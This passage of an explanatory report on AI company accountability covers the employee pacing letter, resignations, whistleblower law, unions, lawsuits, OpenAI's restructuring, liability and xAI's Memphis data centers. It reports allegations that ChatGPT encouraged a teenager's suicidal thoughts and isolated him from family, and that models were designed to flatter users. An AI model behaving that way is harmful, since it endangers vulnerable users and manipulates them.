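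The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count passed 1,200 on the second day, reached 1,324 by August 2, when the software developer Simon Willison noted it, and stood at 1,386 by November. Almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough calculation that divides the early signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn, giving 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most staff did not sign, at least at first, though many of them work in sales or support and may never have considered it.

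The signatories were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously absent.

Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic connected the statement to its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. OpenAI was slightly more guarded, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

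Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Their statement also gives no capability threshold or date for a slowdown and does not specify who would decide. The signatories made no demands of their employers, such as more disclosure or a promise to pause if an agreement came into force.

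Some of them wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that he wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that its vague phrases let readers imagine a much smaller danger than many signatories had in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people and perhaps none of the companies.

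### When management signs too

A letter that the chief executive signs looks more like lobbying than accountability. Here employees and executives jointly petitioned the government, and no company had to explain itself or change anything. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The companies also have a commercial interest in the request, because a limit that binds every rival would hurt each company's business much less than slowing down alone.

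The objection is right that the letter was lobbying, but lobbying can be sincere, and this letter contained an awkward admission. Companies rarely tell a government that their product may soon develop faster than they can control it, least of all when they are preparing to sell shares. Not everyone who signed felt safe, either. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day and counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134. Some of those people may just dislike publicity, but nearly a quarter is a lot for a letter that their own bosses had signed.

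The letter may also be useful later if Congress considers a pacing law and Anthropic opposes it, because a senator could ask Amodei why he signed a petition for the tools to pace AI development. Someone would have to ask, though, and the text is vague enough that he could defend his position in several ways.

Other letters have made demands that employers did not want to meet. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. This counts as accountability by Bovens's generous standard because the staff questioned a decision, judged it and helped to reverse it. But Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, and the staff had no contract or statute to enforce it.

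Staff still oppose their employers most openly over military work. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) recounts that more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2026 to refuse all classified Pentagon work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI also signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to protest against government pressure on AI companies after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down, so the signatories were challenging their own employers as well as the government.

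A letter that management dislikes can also achieve very little. In late 2025, Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's rush into AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that the claim about its climate commitments was "categorically false", and the signatories had no obvious next step.

### Quit or stay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing Pacing the Frontier. He had trained models at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026, and he announced his departure in a long social media post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race to get there first. He left the industry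 and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep quiet or "call for different conditions".

Coxon's resignation was unusual because colleagues who stayed publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are.

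David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

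Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and told himself that others would fix any catastrophic risk in time. If today's researchers reason the same way, their confidence that they do more good inside the companies is weak evidence that they do, because the job itself produces that confidence.

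The case for leaving also assumes that a safety researcher's work helps the company more than it restrains it, by making its products easier to sell and improving its reputation, and that the researcher has somewhere better to go. Joe Benton, for example, agreed with Coxon about the danger but left Anthropic for METR, the evaluator that Anthropic admitted to its offices a few weeks later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every company underinvest in safety, so being on the safety team of the most careful one is not enough. His move also adds to the close ties between METR and Anthropic that METR's critics complain about.

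In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued the opposite, that employees should organise from within. The main argument for staying is that employees can bargain only while the company still needs something from them. Those who resign lose that power at once, whereas a group that stays can threaten to leave, refuse particular tasks or keep asking questions. Enough colleagues must act together, because the company can easily move a single objector to a harmless job. Executives must also believe that the group would leave, and its members must stay independent through years of good pay and friendly colleagues.

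Staying at a company in order to sound the alarm at the critical moment is a riskier plan. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises three doubts about it: companies will probably restrict the most important information to senior people as the stakes rise, an employee gets only one chance to raise the alarm, and the evidence has to be clear enough to convince outsiders, when the actual warning signs may be ambiguous. A junior engineer who joins today with this plan could easily wait for years and never see the relevant document.

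The events of September suggest that the two camps need each other more than they admit. Coxon's resignation drew press attention, but the most informative statements came from Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and so could describe what its staff believed. They might not have spoken if Coxon had not resigned. Shortly afterwards, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and that month he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. The resignation may have hastened both, but Anthropic had already endorsed pacing in July, and the security incidents were pushing the company in the same direction.

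Neither approach has yet given staff much control over the pace of development. In late November, drawing on more than two dozen interviews, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were still clashing with their leaders over whether internal models were becoming too dangerous, and that some wanted all new training to stop. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, Wright (2026) notes the irony that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar worries. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, though Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

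### What whistleblowers risk

Coxon and Robinson mostly gave opinions about their employers' behavior. A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, usually brings specific evidence and takes a greater legal risk.

It is hard to measure how often companies retaliate against whistleblowers. Suppose researchers collected 30 known cases and found retaliation in more than half. That share would not give the odds that the next whistleblower faces, because researchers can study only the cases they know about, and retaliation is often what makes a case known. The sample would leave out engineers who report a fault to a manager and see it fixed, as well as people who are too frightened to report anything. It would therefore miss some of the successes and some of the harm that fear does.

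A count of anonymous whistleblowers would have a similar weakness, because successful anonymous reports leave little for researchers to find and may be more common than any sample suggests. Researchers also couldn't tell from the sample whether anonymity protects people, since those who choose it may have had more to fear already. Thirty cases would also be too few for fine comparisons, because one person would change every percentage by more than three points.

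### What the law protects

California gives AI whistleblowers the most specific legal protection in the United States. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

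SB 53's protection has large gaps, as the autumn's two resignations show. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson's old job might well have qualified, but Coxon worked on making models more capable and probably fell outside the definition, even though he could learn about the next model before most safety staff. The law also excludes contractors. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not an essay in *The Atlantic* or a post on social media. An employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast but cannot point to a specific danger has little protection wherever they complain.

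Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct, but much risky AI development is legal. Federal securities law protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's listing should therefore help an employee who believes the company has misled investors about safety. This protects the public only indirectly, because the employee has to present a danger to everyone as a danger to shareholders.

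Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a more direct remedy in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report serious AI dangers or security flaws, even if the conduct breaks no existing law. One worry is that staff would reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details over ordinary disagreements. A law can reduce that risk by protecting reports to regulators rather than public disclosures, but regulators then need staff who understand the reports.

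European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff, as well as people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Britain protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest, even if no one has broken the law. But even a strong statute usually compensates people after they have lost their jobs, and it cannot make another AI company hire them.

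### The union at Google DeepMind

Unlike a letter, a union could give staff an agreement they can enforce. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's workers in Britain decided to unionise, partly because they were worried that the company was supplying AI to armed forces. The *Financial Times* had already reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union.

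The proposed bargaining unit, the group of employees for whom the union would negotiate, has about 1,200 people. One of its demands is an individual right to refuse work. At present, a researcher who objects to a military project has to persuade a manager, do the work anyway or leave, and the company can handle any of these quietly. With a contractual right to refuse, the company would have to let the researcher decline, and a project that many people declined would be hard to staff.

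A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, which may order a ballot. The union then needs a majority of those who vote. An older rule, which Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish, also required yes votes from at least 40% of all workers in the bargaining unit (480 in a unit of 1,200), so abstentions counted against the union.

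A recognised union would be better organised than 600 people who had signed a letter, but the law would not force Google to negotiate over military work, the issue that brought many of the staff together. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could decline to discuss which customers it serves or whether staff may refuse a project. The union would need a voluntary agreement, or enough support to put pressure on Google, to negotiate on those questions.

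*Unions for AI safety?*, another online discussion, raises further doubts about unions of AI staff. Contributors point out that workers often organise over their own safety but much less often over harms to strangers, such as pollution. They also suggest that companies might screen out cautious applicants if they came to associate safety with slowing the business down. DeepMind's staff are a partial counterexample to the first point, since the people harmed by a military system would mostly be strangers to them. The second is harder to test because companies do not have to say why they reject an applicant.

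### Why many unions back the AI industry

*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) finds that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry, even though most of the people whose jobs AI threatens work outside it. AI executives have given unions reason to oppose the industry. Altman said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away", and Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%.

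Construction unions that support data centers do so for the work. Building a large one takes many electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, often on union terms. The jobs that the finished data center might eliminate mostly belong to other people. An electricians' union that supports the project is serving its own members, even if a call-center worker in another state later loses a job because of it.

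The workers most exposed to AI often have no union. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belonged to one in 2024, and unions are rare among programmers, marketers and junior office staff. Organized labor therefore looks friendlier to AI than workers as a whole may be, because the unions with the clearest stake in the boom are well organized and many of the workers likely to lose from it are not unionized.

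Unions in teaching and entertainment have been more critical. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Pause AI and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also endorsed it. But the teachers' federation also works with the industry. In 2025 it announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its leaders can reasonably argue that teachers need the training in any case, but the money also gives the companies a friendly route into schools.

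Hollywood's unions have gone furthest in writing limits on AI into contracts. After strikes in 2023, screenwriters won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI, and actors won requirements for consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them. These terms bind the studios, which buy AI, but do not restrict what developers train or sell. If enough employers accepted similar limits, developers would lose sales but would still have no obligation to explain themselves to the unions.

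Construction unions have more direct leverage over the developers, who need large numbers of union workers now. The unions could in principle demand safety or disclosure terms in return for supporting a project. But their members pay dues to get work and good wages, and a union leader who delayed a data center over the wording of a safety framework would have to explain the delay to electricians waiting for the job.

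## Lawsuits, attorneys general and liability for harm

Of the methods outsiders have tried, lawsuits come closest to Bovens's full definition of accountability, because a court can compel an answer, judge it independently and impose a binding penalty. But lawsuits are slow and mostly deal with harms that someone has already suffered.

### How a lawsuit works

A plaintiff first needs standing, which roughly means a legally recognised injury of their own. Parents can sue over a child's death, and a neighbour can sue over a data center's pollution. Even someone with good reason to fear that a future model will cause a catastrophe usually can't sue.

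If the judge lets the case proceed, it enters discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Unlike METR, which saw Anthropic's internal records at Anthropic's invitation, a plaintiff can get a developer's emails and test results without the developer's consent. A judge may order the parties to keep them confidential.

Companies can use discovery too. In a case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI asked his parents for a list of the people who had attended his memorial services. In its legal fight with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode. The legal bill alone may give a small campaign group a reason to keep quiet.

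The plaintiff must prove that the company broke a legal duty and that this caused the injury. A winning plaintiff usually receives damages, but a court can also order a company to act, sometimes within days of the lawsuit's filing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The next week a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

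### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that the chatbot encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing the model, and that nobody acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

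OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It said Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had got around safeguards by pretending to write about a character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

Much of that reply concerns causation, which is the hardest part of these cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which often breaks the legal link to anyone else's conduct. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Raines don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they have to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have made a difference to a boy who was already in serious trouble. The chat logs help them by providing a written record of everything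 the product did, which few product cases have.

It also matters whether a chatbot counts as a product. If it does, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that well-developed product liability law applies. A plaintiff may then be able to win by showing that the design was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. If the law treats the chatbot's output as a service or as expression, the company has more defences. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. The decision didn't establish that the chatbot had caused a death.

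In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 other suits and paused them all until a single trial judge took over. Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs had asked for this, arguing that the cases involved the same product and would need terabytes of the same data. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines, who had sued first, objected. A federal judge later refused to pause a related wrongful-death case because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

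By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the Raines' case was still pending. Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, who lives in Lebanon, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led his 15-year-old son Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

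The litigation has probably already affected OpenAI's behaviour. Within weeks of the Raines' complaint, the company announced parental controls and changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But these were the company's own choices, and no court has yet said whether they are enough.

### Attorneys general and broken promises

State attorneys general can avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can often prove deception under consumer-protection law without showing that a false claim caused any particular death. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and brought the first state lawsuit against the company and Altman (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as deceiving the public, and parents in particular,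 by saying that OpenAI's products were safe when they were not.

The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing models to flatter users and make them dependent. They also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints rely partly on whistleblowers' warnings, so a disclosure may become evidence against the company even if it changed nothing inside it.

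The states also point to OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Citing such pledges gives voluntary promises some legal force, which scorecards can't do. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since attorneys general would then have less to sue over. Laws that require developers to publish specific commitments would reduce that incentive.

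### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to train its chatbot, Claude. Discovery showed that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries in 2021, as Judge William Alsup recounted in his June 2025 ruling.

Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some uses without permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a permanent library. A trial over the piracy was due in December 2025, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion instead.

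Alsup's successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. It covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, and rights holders have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Most of the 7 million files brought no payment, partly because the deal excluded duplicates and books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026).

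Some authors complained that $3,000 was too little. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the payment is four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. Martínez-Olguín replied that the objectors had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. She cut the lawyers' fees to about $101 million from the $187.5 million they requested, and two firms left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Authors were due to receive about 70% of each award in the week of November 23 and the rest after Anthropic's final payment into the fund, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

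Anthropic's settlement is the largest known copyright recovery, but it equals only about 0.3% of The Information's estimate for the company's recent computing deals. It also leaves Alsup's fair-use ruling in place, as Anthropic quickly pointed out. Developers learned that they should buy the books they train on, which is a change in conduct, but authors gained no general right to refuse training or charge for it.

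### What a sealed settlement hides

The public knows this much about Bartz because it was a class action, and a judge must approve a class settlement after a public process. In most other cases the two sides can settle privately. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, including the one that had produced the free speech ruling, without disclosing the terms.

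A confidential settlement can hide the amount paid, any changes the company agreed to make, and the internal documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers read. The documents may matter most, because they might show that engineers had known about a fault for months. Without them, the next family to sue has to start again, and a regulator may never learn which questions to ask.

Families may still have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement, such as needing the money or wanting to keep their child's private messages from being read aloud in court. It would be unfair to make them continue a lawsuit for everyone else's benefit. Some states limit secrecy instead. Florida, for instance, refuses to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard. A court could also publish the safety evidence while keeping the family's details and the settlement amount private.

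### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which gave its critics a legal route they don't have against an ordinary company. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. That group is too large and loosely defined for its members to sue as beneficiaries, so the law leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. California's attorney general had authority because OpenAI operates there, and Delaware's because it is incorporated there.

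In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its charity would have given up control of the business in exchange for shares. Dozens of California nonprofits, organised by the San Francisco Foundation, urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025 an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that money could not compensate the charity for losing control, because the charity existed to control a possibly dangerous technology.

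OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The final deal, in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general allowed the deal on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

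On paper, the committee has a stronger power to stop a release than any embedded evaluator has, and OpenAI can't simply withdraw it, because it made the commitment to two law enforcement agencies. The weakness is that the committee's members are OpenAI directors, and when the deal closed almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that such a foundation would ever overrule the business. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, the committee's power will count for more once the committee has used it.

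Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued to enforce its mission. A federal judge sent the claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. The case put private notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, into the public record but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Even a victory would have been an unusual form of public accountability, because Musk also owned a rival AI company.

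### What a stock market listing adds

The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's listing followed in November. A listed American company must publish audited accounts, describe its main risks and promptly report certain major events. Investors who bought shares under a misleading prospectus can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. To sue over later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness.

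Shareholders can also propose resolutions, for example to demand a report on military contracts. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder had to have held $2,000 of stock for three years or $25,000 for one, so most people who bought at Anthropic's listing would have to wait. The resolutions are usually advisory, and founders or early investors often hold enough votes to defeat them.

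Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which applies to Anthropic, lets shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares to sue, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, which a pension fund or a determined charity could afford. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because courts defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

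Like the securities law that protects whistleblowers, these duties serve investors first and the public only indirectly.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability also influences companies that have not been sued. Suppose a release has a probability p of causing harm worth H dollars. A company that would have to pay in full faces an expected cost of pH, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the harm. If its assets, A, are smaller than H, it can lose only A, so its expected cost is only pA. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

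Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company behind it has $50 billion in assets. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected cost is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk entirely would be well worth it for society, but a company considering only its own money would skip it because the safeguard costs more than the company expects to lose.

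A developer may be able to pay less in damages than its market value suggests, because that value consists largely of profits that investors expect in future, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. A company worth $1 trillion beforehand might have little more than its computers left to pay a large number of creditors. This hardly affects cases like Raine or Bartz, because the companies can afford to pay for individual deaths and for pirated books. The problem grows with the size of the harm, so ordinary liability gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

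### Weil's remedy and its limits

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through damages they can afford for smaller accidents. If a system caused modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Plaintiffs would not have to prove malice or recklessness, as they usually must today. Weil would also treat developing dangerous systems as an unusually hazardous activity, like blasting, so developers would pay for certain harms even if they had been careful.

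In the invented example, liability leaves $950 million of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. A punitive award of $9.5 billion for that accident would add $950 million to the company's expected costs, giving it a reason to buy the $200 million safeguard, and the company could survive the award. But if the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company owns. The remedy therefore works only if the smaller accidents are fairly common and closely related to the catastrophe.

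The proposal is most vulnerable to criticism because somebody also has to estimate those probabilities. Causation is hard to prove even when a jury has one death and a complete chat log to examine. Here the jury would have to decide how likely it was that a disaster would have happened, with well-paid experts giving answers that differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil can reply that regulators, insurers and the companies already have to guess at the same numbers, and that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero. That is a good reply, but it supports a rough surcharge better than a precise one.

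The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and the award above is 475 times the compensation. But the Court upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. However, it ruled in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A court might well accept some version of Weil's damages, though probably a much smaller one than his theory requires.

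Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, $150 billion would be available to victims, and the company would face about 15% of the expected harm instead of 5%. An insurer would also have its own money at stake, so it might inspect the company, charge more for poor safeguards or refuse to cover a reckless release.

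Insurers do this best when they have long records of similar, independent losses. Frontier AI offers few records, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources thought the figure was much lower. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, began offering them wording to exclude generative AI from general business cover. Governments can create a market for frightening risks, as they did for nuclear power. American reactor operators must each buy $500 million of private cover and share further losses up to roughly $16 billion. But Congress capped their liability in return, and a similar cap for AI would bring back the gap that Weil wants to close.

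Some harms are too large to compensate. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be no plaintiffs or courts. Weil's proposed punitive damages are meant for this case, since they would make the company pay after a smaller accident, while plaintiffs can still collect. They fail if no smaller accident comes first, as when an AI system behaves well until it is capable of enormous damage. A tax imposed before any harm would not depend on an accident.

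Very large awards could also make accidents harder to learn from. A developer that might owe $9.5 billion over a $20 million accident has a strong reason to keep the case out of court, and could offer the victim ten times the damage in exchange for silence. Weil's scheme would therefore work much better alongside mandatory incident reporting and limits on secret settlements.

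## Data centers and the communities that bear their costs

People can object to a data center before it is built, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after harm has occurred. A developer can change its software overnight without permission, but its computers need land and a great deal of electricity, and public bodies control much of the access to both. Cities and counties decide zoning, health or environmental agencies issue air permits for generators, state commissions approve the terms on which utilities supply power, and legislators and councils grant tax breaks. Each can refuse or attach conditions, and many of the officials who run them are elected locally.

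### xAI in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. Local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center. The center represents xAI's opponents, so its wording calls for some caution, but readers can check most of the events against public records.

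xAI soon began installing gas turbines at the site to generate its own power. In August the law center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the turbines' permits, and the department had none. It later took the position that temporary turbines did not need them. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The law center then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation.

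Hundreds of people attended a hearing that month, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. In June the law center gave notice that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines, and in July the health department approved the 15 turbines the company had applied for.

The NAACP and a local group appealed on July 16, 2025. The same day, an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from xAI's second Memphis data center. By November, neighbors were complaining about turbine noise. A Memphis board dismissed the appeal as moot in December, meaning it saw no dispute left to decide.

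In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even temporary turbines need permits. Days later xAI applied to Mississippi for a permit to run 41 turbines in Southaven. Nobody spoke in xAI's favour at a three-hour hearing in February, and the state granted the permit three weeks later. Residents of both states had now questioned the project before an agency that could refuse it, and both agencies approved it.

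The health concerns are serious, though much of the evidence consists of projections. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that can worsen heart and lung disease. South Memphis already had elevated asthma rates and a cancer risk four times the national average, according to SELC (2025). The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* estimates that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

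*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from the same environmental law group, Earthjustice, gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons. The two figures may cover different sets of turbines, and both describe the plant's potential rather than measured emissions. The law center's timeline cites a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, a modest change that could also have other causes. xAI told the television station WREG that emission controls would make its Memphis site the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country.

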